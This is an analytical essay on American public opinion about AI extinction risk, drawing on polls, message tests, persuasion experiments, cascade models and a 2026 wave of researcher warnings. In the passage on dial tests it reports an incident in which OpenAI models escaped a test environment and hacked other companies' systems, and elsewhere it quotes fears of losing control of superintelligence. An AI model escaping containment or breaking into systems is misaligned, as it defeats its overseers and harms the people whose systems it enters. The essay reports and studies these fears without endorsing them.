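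The paper's best-supported explanation is that extinction by AI has no link to people's own lives. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was the most and which the least compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

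This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the winning message would get anyone to sign anything. Three messages are also too few to judge a theme well. One line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have lowered the average for that theme.

Still, the result fits what people search for online. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low in absolute terms. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that any parent can imagine such a loss, whereas nobody has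 experienced an AI takeover.

A personal link may not be enough, though. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the theme that did best in the message test, but they rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Polls differ on how personal the threat feels. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI mostly hurt job creation in the US and 21% thought it helped (Balara, 2026). They split almost evenly on their own lives, 30% to 26%, which suggests that many saw AI as a problem for other people. But in a Quinnipiac University poll a month earlier, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from the year before (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Both results could be right, since Fox asked about the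 present and Quinnipiac about the future. Either way, AI was the top issue for only 1% in May and June.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks opinion could shift quickly once people feel AI's effects. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The comparison works better for lost jobs than for extinction, because voters couldn't react to extinction after it happened. Some smaller disaster would have to make them feel the danger first.

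### Powerlessness and competition from other issues

People might also leave AI off their list because they think nobody can do anything about it. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 67% of Americans doubted that the government would ensure the appropriate use of AI, including 20% who were certain that it would not. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 75% expected someone to build expert-level AI, 67% expected superhuman AI, and half thought that expert-level AI would come with minimal safeguards. In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He also brought up *The Terminator*, so he had heard of more dramatic dangers than losing his job.

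These answers show distrust and a sense of inevitability, but people can feel both without giving up. The respondents who knew the most about current AI were the most likely to expect expert-level AI (86% did), and they called more strongly for regulation than those who knew the least. Distrust can make people angry, and anger often draws people into politics. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

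People who worry about AI can also be powerless because they have nobody to vote for. Even a voter who cares about AI above everything else needs candidates who differ on it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

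AI also has to compete with other worries, which in 2026 included high prices and a war. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, says in techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) that voters can prioritize only a limited number of issues, and that a new one must be "pretty acute or powerful" to become one of them. A lack of news about AI probably doesn't explain its low priority. In June, 48% of registered voters told Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, that they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs and access. Yet voters in Puck's poll that month were more than three times as likely to name health care as AI among the country's two biggest problems.

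Competition from other issues is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, and it applies whether or not people believe the extinction risk is real. But it can't explain why extinction did worse than jobs and children in the message test, where it competed only with other messages about AI. The lack of a personal link is still the best explanation for that result.

### What people say they want

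When pollsters ask about AI directly, most Americans say it is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

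The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although there was also optimism about scientific advances.

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey had gone further a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. Three in ten thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited, but its survey also included arguments for the technology, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

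Support for an immediate pause is hard to reconcile with support for slowing down but not stopping. The conflict may arise partly because Bryson Gillette let people support several approaches at once. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were both at least as popular as the pause. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have supported both a pause and regulating AI like software, even though most software is sold in the US without prior approval. These people were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing a policy.

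Even a vague wish for slower AI development can matter in politics. Only 8% of adults say that AI is developing too slowly, so a candidate has little to gain by promising to speed it up. But a politician who does nothing also risks little, as long as hardly anyone bases their vote on the issue.

### The missing price

Most of these questions let people ask for a slowdown without giving anything up. A respondent can tell AP-NORC that human control, economic growth and competition with China are all extremely important without having to choose between them. Similarly, people told Bryson Gillette that they wanted both cures for diseases and a pause, though a long enough pause might delay the cures.

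Even survey questions that mention a drawback may not mention one that bothers people. EconoTimes reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. But most people think AI is developing too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit.

Rutgers came closer to posing a real choice by asking people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Respondents preferred strict regulation by 59% to 25%. But losing innovation is abstract, and the answers might or might not change if the question named a delayed cancer drug, a smaller pension or a Chinese lead in military AI. A pollster could find out by presenting different groups with different losses and seeing at what point support begins to fall.

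Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, raises the same problem about another popular response to AI, a universal basic income, which is a regular government payment to everyone. Voters say they would support one if AI caused the widespread problems people fear, but she points out that their support depends on whether they imagine $15,000 or $50,000. Support for slowing AI is just as hard to interpret when each person imagines a different slowdown, perhaps one whose drawbacks fall on other people.

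Voters asked to name the biggest issue face a small trade-off, because naming AI means leaving something else out. When voters polled by Puck in June had to choose just one issue, 29% chose the cost of living and 1% chose AI.

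## How people come to believe that AI could end humanity

No one has lived through a human extinction, so people who expect AI to cause one must base that belief on something else, such as films, news stories, their own use of chatbots, arguments or other people's opinions. Researchers have tested some of these sources much better than others, and even the good experiments mostly measure opinions minutes after people read or hear something.

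### Fiction

Most people saw dangerous AI on screen years before they could use AI themselves. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents hadn't seen any of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

Viewers seem to take images from these films more than forecasts. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying scientific or technical subjects, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. The students described the best and worst futures with AI that they could imagine and, separately, the future they expected. They imagined bad futures easily, and about a third used a well-known film as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, with better health care and fewer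 dangerous jobs. They did not usually expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people evidently pick up these images without being fans.

This could help explain why many more people accept that AI could cause human extinction when a pollster raises it than mention it unprompted. They already know the idea, but they associate it with films.

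There is less evidence that fiction changes what people believe. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked participants which science fiction films they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, and the other half answered them last. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they answered the film questions first.

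Science fiction fans are not more hostile to AI in general, however. In a University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch any. People who enjoy stories about technology may like technology whatever happens in the stories. To find out whether the stories change people's views, researchers would have to assign viewers at random to different films or shows. A documentary would suit such a test better than *The Terminator*, because its makers present the danger as real. *The AI Doc* (2026), in which a father-to-be tries to find out what AI will mean for his child's world, would be an obvious candidate.

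### News coverage

Critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this claim the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't change them to fit the results.

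The three experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes would matter.

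| What participants rated | Scale | Effect of the existential risk headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February), +0.25 (June) | Yes, both |
| The same | 1 to 10 | +0.31 (June) | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February), +0.12 (June) | February only |
| The same | 1 to 10 | +0.14 (June) | No |
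| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), +0.07 (June) | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), +0.11 (June) | No, though May came close |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, and at the usual standard of evidence three or four of those would look true by chance. The clearest result is that reading five headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The shift was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but five headlines is little exposure.

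If the warnings had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one rating did. In May, readers of the existential risk headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the larger June experiment found no such fall. In June, participants in every group still rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. They also gave the two about the same score for impact. That is odd if they took the existential risks literally, because few things would matter as much as the end of humanity.

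This is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction, but it doesn't completely answer the critics. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms, so nobody had the chance to forget them. Institutions can also be distracted, because legislatures have limited committee hours and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't address funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

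Longer reading can make people gloomier about AI without convincing them that it will escape control. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans between January and May 2026 to read packets of articles and answer questions before and after. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that nobody understands how language models "think", affects readers' views. It made little or no difference among the 718 people who read the packets on that question. Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI with nuclear weapons.

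Those 97 came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change and no change. For AI's effect on society, the data fit a real change about 147,000 times better, so opinions almost certainly changed, though the factor doesn't measure by how much. For safety testing, the factor was 37. The data were inconclusive on whether opinions changed about the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the result most relevant to extinction.

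Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to read the alarming articles, but they compared those readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with the other groups' answers. Some of the change could therefore come from spending half an hour thinking about AI. They also collected the second set of answers immediately after the reading, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

Outside experiments, people choose their own news, and much of the news about AI is optimistic. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* describes an analysis of *New York Times* coverage that found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI, though the analysis predates ChatGPT. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social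 progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. News may give people more to say both for and against AI.

### Using AI

Someone who has watched a chatbot get a simple sum wrong may find it hard to believe that its successors could take over the world, but a person who has seen one finish a week's work in an hour may have less trouble believing it. Either reaction would be reasonable, and the surveys can't show which is more common.

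Wilkins (2026) bases the title of *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* on Gallup's figures. In 2026, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, more than in 2024, and the share who thought it did more harm than good had also risen. But that share was just as high in 2023, when fewer people had tried the technology, so growing familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The figures also track the population rather than individuals, so the people who learned more may not be the ones who turned against AI.

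*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and finds no improvement in views of AI science, even though more people were using AI. This suggests that the public may not relax as the novelty wears off. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences. In 2023, YouGov compared users with non-users, but giving a random group of non-users a current AI agent for a month would show more about fear of extinction and would not be very expensive.

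### Argument

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the event themselves and report what the audience thought at the start and at the end in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

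About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

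In the same survey, agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates.

Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | Respondents | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
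| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The fall among experts comes from two people. The categories are also flawed, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might well have decided that she had known only "a little" before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

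The members of this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their answers reflect that. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Of this audience, 93% agreed with the global priority sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These answers therefore can't show what the public believes, or how much a less interested audience would have changed its views.

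Self-selection doesn't explain the rise, because the same 89 people answered twice. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Some people may have raised their estimates because others in the room seemed to agree with the speaker, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped to find, though the polling was anonymous. Kestin and Soares could have partly addressed this by inviting more people than they had room for, choosing attendees by lot, and surveying the rest at the same two times. Still, little else can have happened to the audience in that hour, so it is reasonable to conclude that the event caused most of the rise. It is unclear whether the arguments, the speaker or the other people there caused it, and whether anyone still gave the higher number a month later.

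Arguments have much less effect in writing. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal poll in which Americans gave their p(doom), read one short argument, and gave their p(doom) again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools, raised estimates more than arguments about hostile new minds.

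One of the arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the others, though it raised their estimates less than most did. Much of the movement in the poll must therefore be noise.

In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that hearing counterarguments may affect whether people raise or lower their estimates. The Harvard audience raised its estimates on average despite hearing objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

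Specialists are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the views of 111 AI experts did not change significantly after short readings. Many had an objection ready, and one wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament also barely changed their views after four months of argument. A talk like the one at Harvard may work best on people who are curious and have not yet taken a side, and there are fewer such people each time the subject is in the news.

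### Other people's opinions

Very few people can check the technical case themselves, so everyone else has to decide whom to trust. Campaigners usually point to the experts, but in AI Impacts' poll the argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that the experts may have come across as reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believed, while the median participant had started at 11%.

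Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compared two ways of making an AI catastrophe seem plausible. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each line. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into other companies' systems. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them.

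They also began to mention films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Terminator*, but only after the new script had mentioned Hollywood. This fits what the students in Budapest said. The films had given people a picture that they didn't take literally until a news story made it look possible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, had no control group and didn't report the size of its groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, a single documented incident may do more to convince people than any number of famous signatories, at least among conservatives. But belief may matter less for policy than campaigners assume, since participants in the July round supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

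The people who influence us most are often not famous. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research going back to the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced more by trusted people in their own communities than by the mass media. Some campaigners have drawn the same lesson. At a gathering about how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, said that the field had plenty of research and now needed communicators (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

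### Availability cascades

When people learn from one another, a belief can spread much faster than the evidence for it. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described one way this happens, the availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, and so they repeat it more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies the idea to the public argument of September 2026. It works roughly like this:

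1. Somebody makes a striking claim, and it happens to reach a lot of people.
2. Those people can now call the claim to mind easily. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of it, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic, so the claim seems likelier.
3. Some of them repeat it, because they believe it or because it makes them look well informed.
4. Journalists and politicians notice the interest and respond to it, which gives the claim a wider audience.
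5. The new audience hears it from several directions and takes this as confirmation.

People can give too much weight to agreement among their friends. If ten friends have each looked into AI risk and reached the same conclusion, their agreement is strong evidence, but if all ten read the same post, it is only about as strong as that one post. Someone who hears only their conclusions can't tell which happened.

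Reasonable people can come to agree that AI is dangerous through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose two people have said publicly that AI is dangerous. A third has looked into it and leans slightly the other way, but she reasons that two judgements outweigh one and agrees with them. A fourth now sees three people in agreement and has even more reason to go along, although the third added no information of her own. A cascade can begin with something as trivial as which post an algorithm promoted. As Lichtenberg notes, the original claim may still be true, since a cascade spreads sound warnings as readily as false alarms.

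### Preference cascades

Unlike an availability cascade, which changes people's minds, a preference cascade changes only what they are willing to say. Each person holds a view privately but keeps quiet for fear of looking silly or losing friends. When enough others speak up, the fear goes away, and opinion seems to change suddenly.

In a hypothetical workplace of 100 people, everyone privately thinks that AI could end humanity. They differ only in how many colleagues must say so before they will.

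| People | Will speak once this share of the others has spoken | Total speaking after they join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 10 | 5% | 15 |
| 15 | 15% | 30 |
| 30 | 30% | 60 |
| 40 | 60% | 100 |

The first five speak without encouragement. They prompt the next ten to speak, who prompt the next 15, and soon everyone has spoken. Now suppose that the ten people in the second row are slightly more timid and need 6% of their colleagues to speak first, instead of 5%. The first five speak and nobody joins them. A visitor would think that the first workplace was terrified of AI and the second hardly cared, though private opinion is the same in both. Such shifts are hard to predict because an ordinary poll may measure what people think, but not how many others each of them is waiting for.

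It isn't clear that many people are hiding a fear of extinction. A preference cascade requires people to underestimate how many others share their view, but respondents in Elsey and Moss's 2023 poll guessed that the fear was more common than their own answers suggested.

The pressure could also work in the other direction. Derek Leben, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Wilkins quotes, says people who dislike AI are increasingly scrutinising the attitudes of their friends, family and colleagues. In those circles, enthusiasts may keep quiet, which would make opposition to AI look more common than it is.

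### Telling a cascade from learning

A sudden rise in fear of AI could come from either kind of cascade, or from people learning something new. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, anyone who had thought that AI systems would stay where their developers put them had good reason to reconsider. Neither the size nor the speed of the rise is enough to tell which explanation is right.

An experiment could test whether people come to believe that AI could end humanity through repetition or by learning from evidence. Researchers could show everyone the same warning and vary only how many people had apparently shared it. If belief rose with the number of shares, repetition would be causing the increase. They could then hold that number constant and vary the quality of the evidence. People who are learning should respond more to a documented incident than to an unsupported assertion, and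 they should lower their estimates when the evidence is reassuring. AI Impacts' paragraph about music was a crude version of this test, and participants did not do very well on it.

To test for a preference cascade, a pollster could compare what people say in private with what they say in public. The pollster could ask half a sample anonymously whether AI is likely to end humanity, tell the other half that their answers will appear under their names, and repeat the poll over a year. If the share saying yes stayed flat in the anonymous group but rose to the same level in the named group, people would have become more willing to say what they believed without changing their minds. If both shares rose together, people would have changed their minds, and the pollster would still have to find out whether evidence or repetition had persuaded them.

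## What happened when AI researchers stated their own odds of extinction

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

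Coxon didn't put a number on the danger, but within hours Evan Hubinger replied with one. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, added that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

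Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a clarification in which he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Coxon's decade ends in 2030 and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, but retellings soon merged the two periods. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's account, gives Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4% would fall before 2031.

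### Replies from the companies and from politicians

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists nine researchers, including Coxon, who voiced alarm within about 72 hours. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and had published a blog post about his concerns earlier the same week (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board on 9 September. According to Axios, he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die".

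Nine people who chose to speak can't show what thousands of their colleagues think, especially when a journalist has picked them because they agreed. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is a better guide, and its median answer to a similar question was 5%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview published that Sunday, he said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". But paddo compared his essay with Coxon's posts and found that they agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress,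 and his proposal let Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg records that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", that a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and that a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his reason, that the builders themselves "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He had been drafting the bill before Coxon resigned, so the thread mainly gave him an argument for it.

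### Why this warning spread

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views on Wednesday 9 September, and paddo counted 169 million by Sunday. Huamani writes that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. Earlier resignations drew far less attention. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, got about 1 million.

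paddo's explanation is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said, while earlier leavers had met with silence. That probably helped, but it can't be enough. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, among them co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Far more insiders spoke on that occasion, and some were much more senior than Hubinger. Yet Lichtenberg, who counts the letter among Coxon's predecessors, found that none of the earlier episodes brought such a quick response from politicians on both sides. One obvious difference is the language. "Kill all humans" needs no explanation, and "deliberately pacing" does.

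Lichtenberg puts more weight on the audience's mood. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI risk in May 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, and people who already dislike an industry are likely to pass on bad news about it. This account can explain why the same message did so much better in September than in February, though opinion on data centres was already turning when Sharma resigned.

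paddo also calls the episode a preference cascade, a term he takes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That may be right about junior staff who had kept quiet. It fits their employers less well, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. Millions of people were learning something that had been on the public record for three years.

### Doubts about Coxon's account

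Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months. But paddo, relying on the Daily Caller, says he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most, and some critics say six weeks. On any of these accounts, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He revealed no hidden wrongdoing, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, though Axios calls him one. His charge of irresponsibility was a judgement about where the race was heading. His short stay weakens that charge, because he had little time to watch how Anthropic made decisions. It weakens his claim about what AI researchers believe much less. Hubinger and Marks, who had no such gap in their knowledge, confirmed that claim.

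The thread was not spontaneous either. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Preparation has no bearing on whether a warning is sound, but it does make the view count a poorer measure of spontaneous public alarm.

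The accusation of fear marketing caught on. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which could value it at $2 trillion. Critics argued that a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and that such a company may welcome regulation its smaller rivals can't afford. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarks that the subject returned to the news just as AI companies were approaching IPOs and their products were taking off.

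Coxon's finances don't fit the accusation very well. Anthropic's employees get to keep their shares only after six months, and he left two months before that. He still has a financial interest in OpenAI through his equity, but publicly calling a company irresponsible is unlikely to raise its value. The companies' other messages don't fit the accusation either. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had toned down his warning about white-collar jobs and that Altman had changed his message in a similar way, with both companies heading for IPOs. They apparently thought investors and the public wanted reassurance. Hubinger, meanwhile, had told anyone thinking of buying shares that Anthropic did not know how to solve its central safety problem.

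Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blames the atmosphere inside the AI companies for it. On this view, Coxon's warning was sincere but wrong, and reflected a belief he had absorbed from the people around him.

Benthall's main complaint is that the warnings are vague. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard (how likely the dangerous event is), exposure (how much is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly the event would damage it). An engineer can estimate all three for a flood. For extinction by AI, the exposure is every human life, present and future, but the hazard is specified only as "AI", which covers many things. He also asks what outcomes Marks could have meant by "similarly bad". Hubinger narrows the hazard somewhat by mentioning recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't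 explain how a superintelligent system would kill everyone. Even Axios, which thought it reckless to ignore the warnings, admitted that outsiders could not validate them.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

The same statement can be strong evidence from one person and weak evidence from another, depending on how many times more likely that person is to make it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the new odds equal the original odds multiplied by that ratio.

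Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If she hears a warning that is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, her odds triple to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is now 0.75 divided by 1.75, or 43%. If the warning were only 1.2 times as likely, her odds would rise to 0.3 and her probability to 23%.

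It may help to imagine 1,000 situations like hers, where the danger is real in 200 of them. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| | A researcher who gives up shares | An executive about to sell shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the danger is real | 60% (120 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) |
| Warns if it isn't | 20% (160 of 800) | 50% (400 of 800) |
| Chance that the danger is real, after a warning | 120 of 280, or 43% | 120 of 520, or 23% |
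| Chance that the danger is real, after silence | 80 of 720, or 11% | 80 of 480, or 17% |

The executive is just as likely as the researcher to warn of a real danger, but his warning is weaker evidence because he has other reasons to give one. A warning from a campaigner who has predicted disaster for 20 years is also weaker evidence, because she would have kept predicting it whatever the companies had built. Hubinger's post is stronger evidence than an average warning from Anthropic because he admitted that his own field was not on track, which people seldom do without a reason.

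Anyone who becomes more worried when researchers warn of danger should become somewhat less worried when researchers who are free to speak give no warning. If they instead treat silence as proof of a cover-up, they learn nothing from whether researchers speak up.

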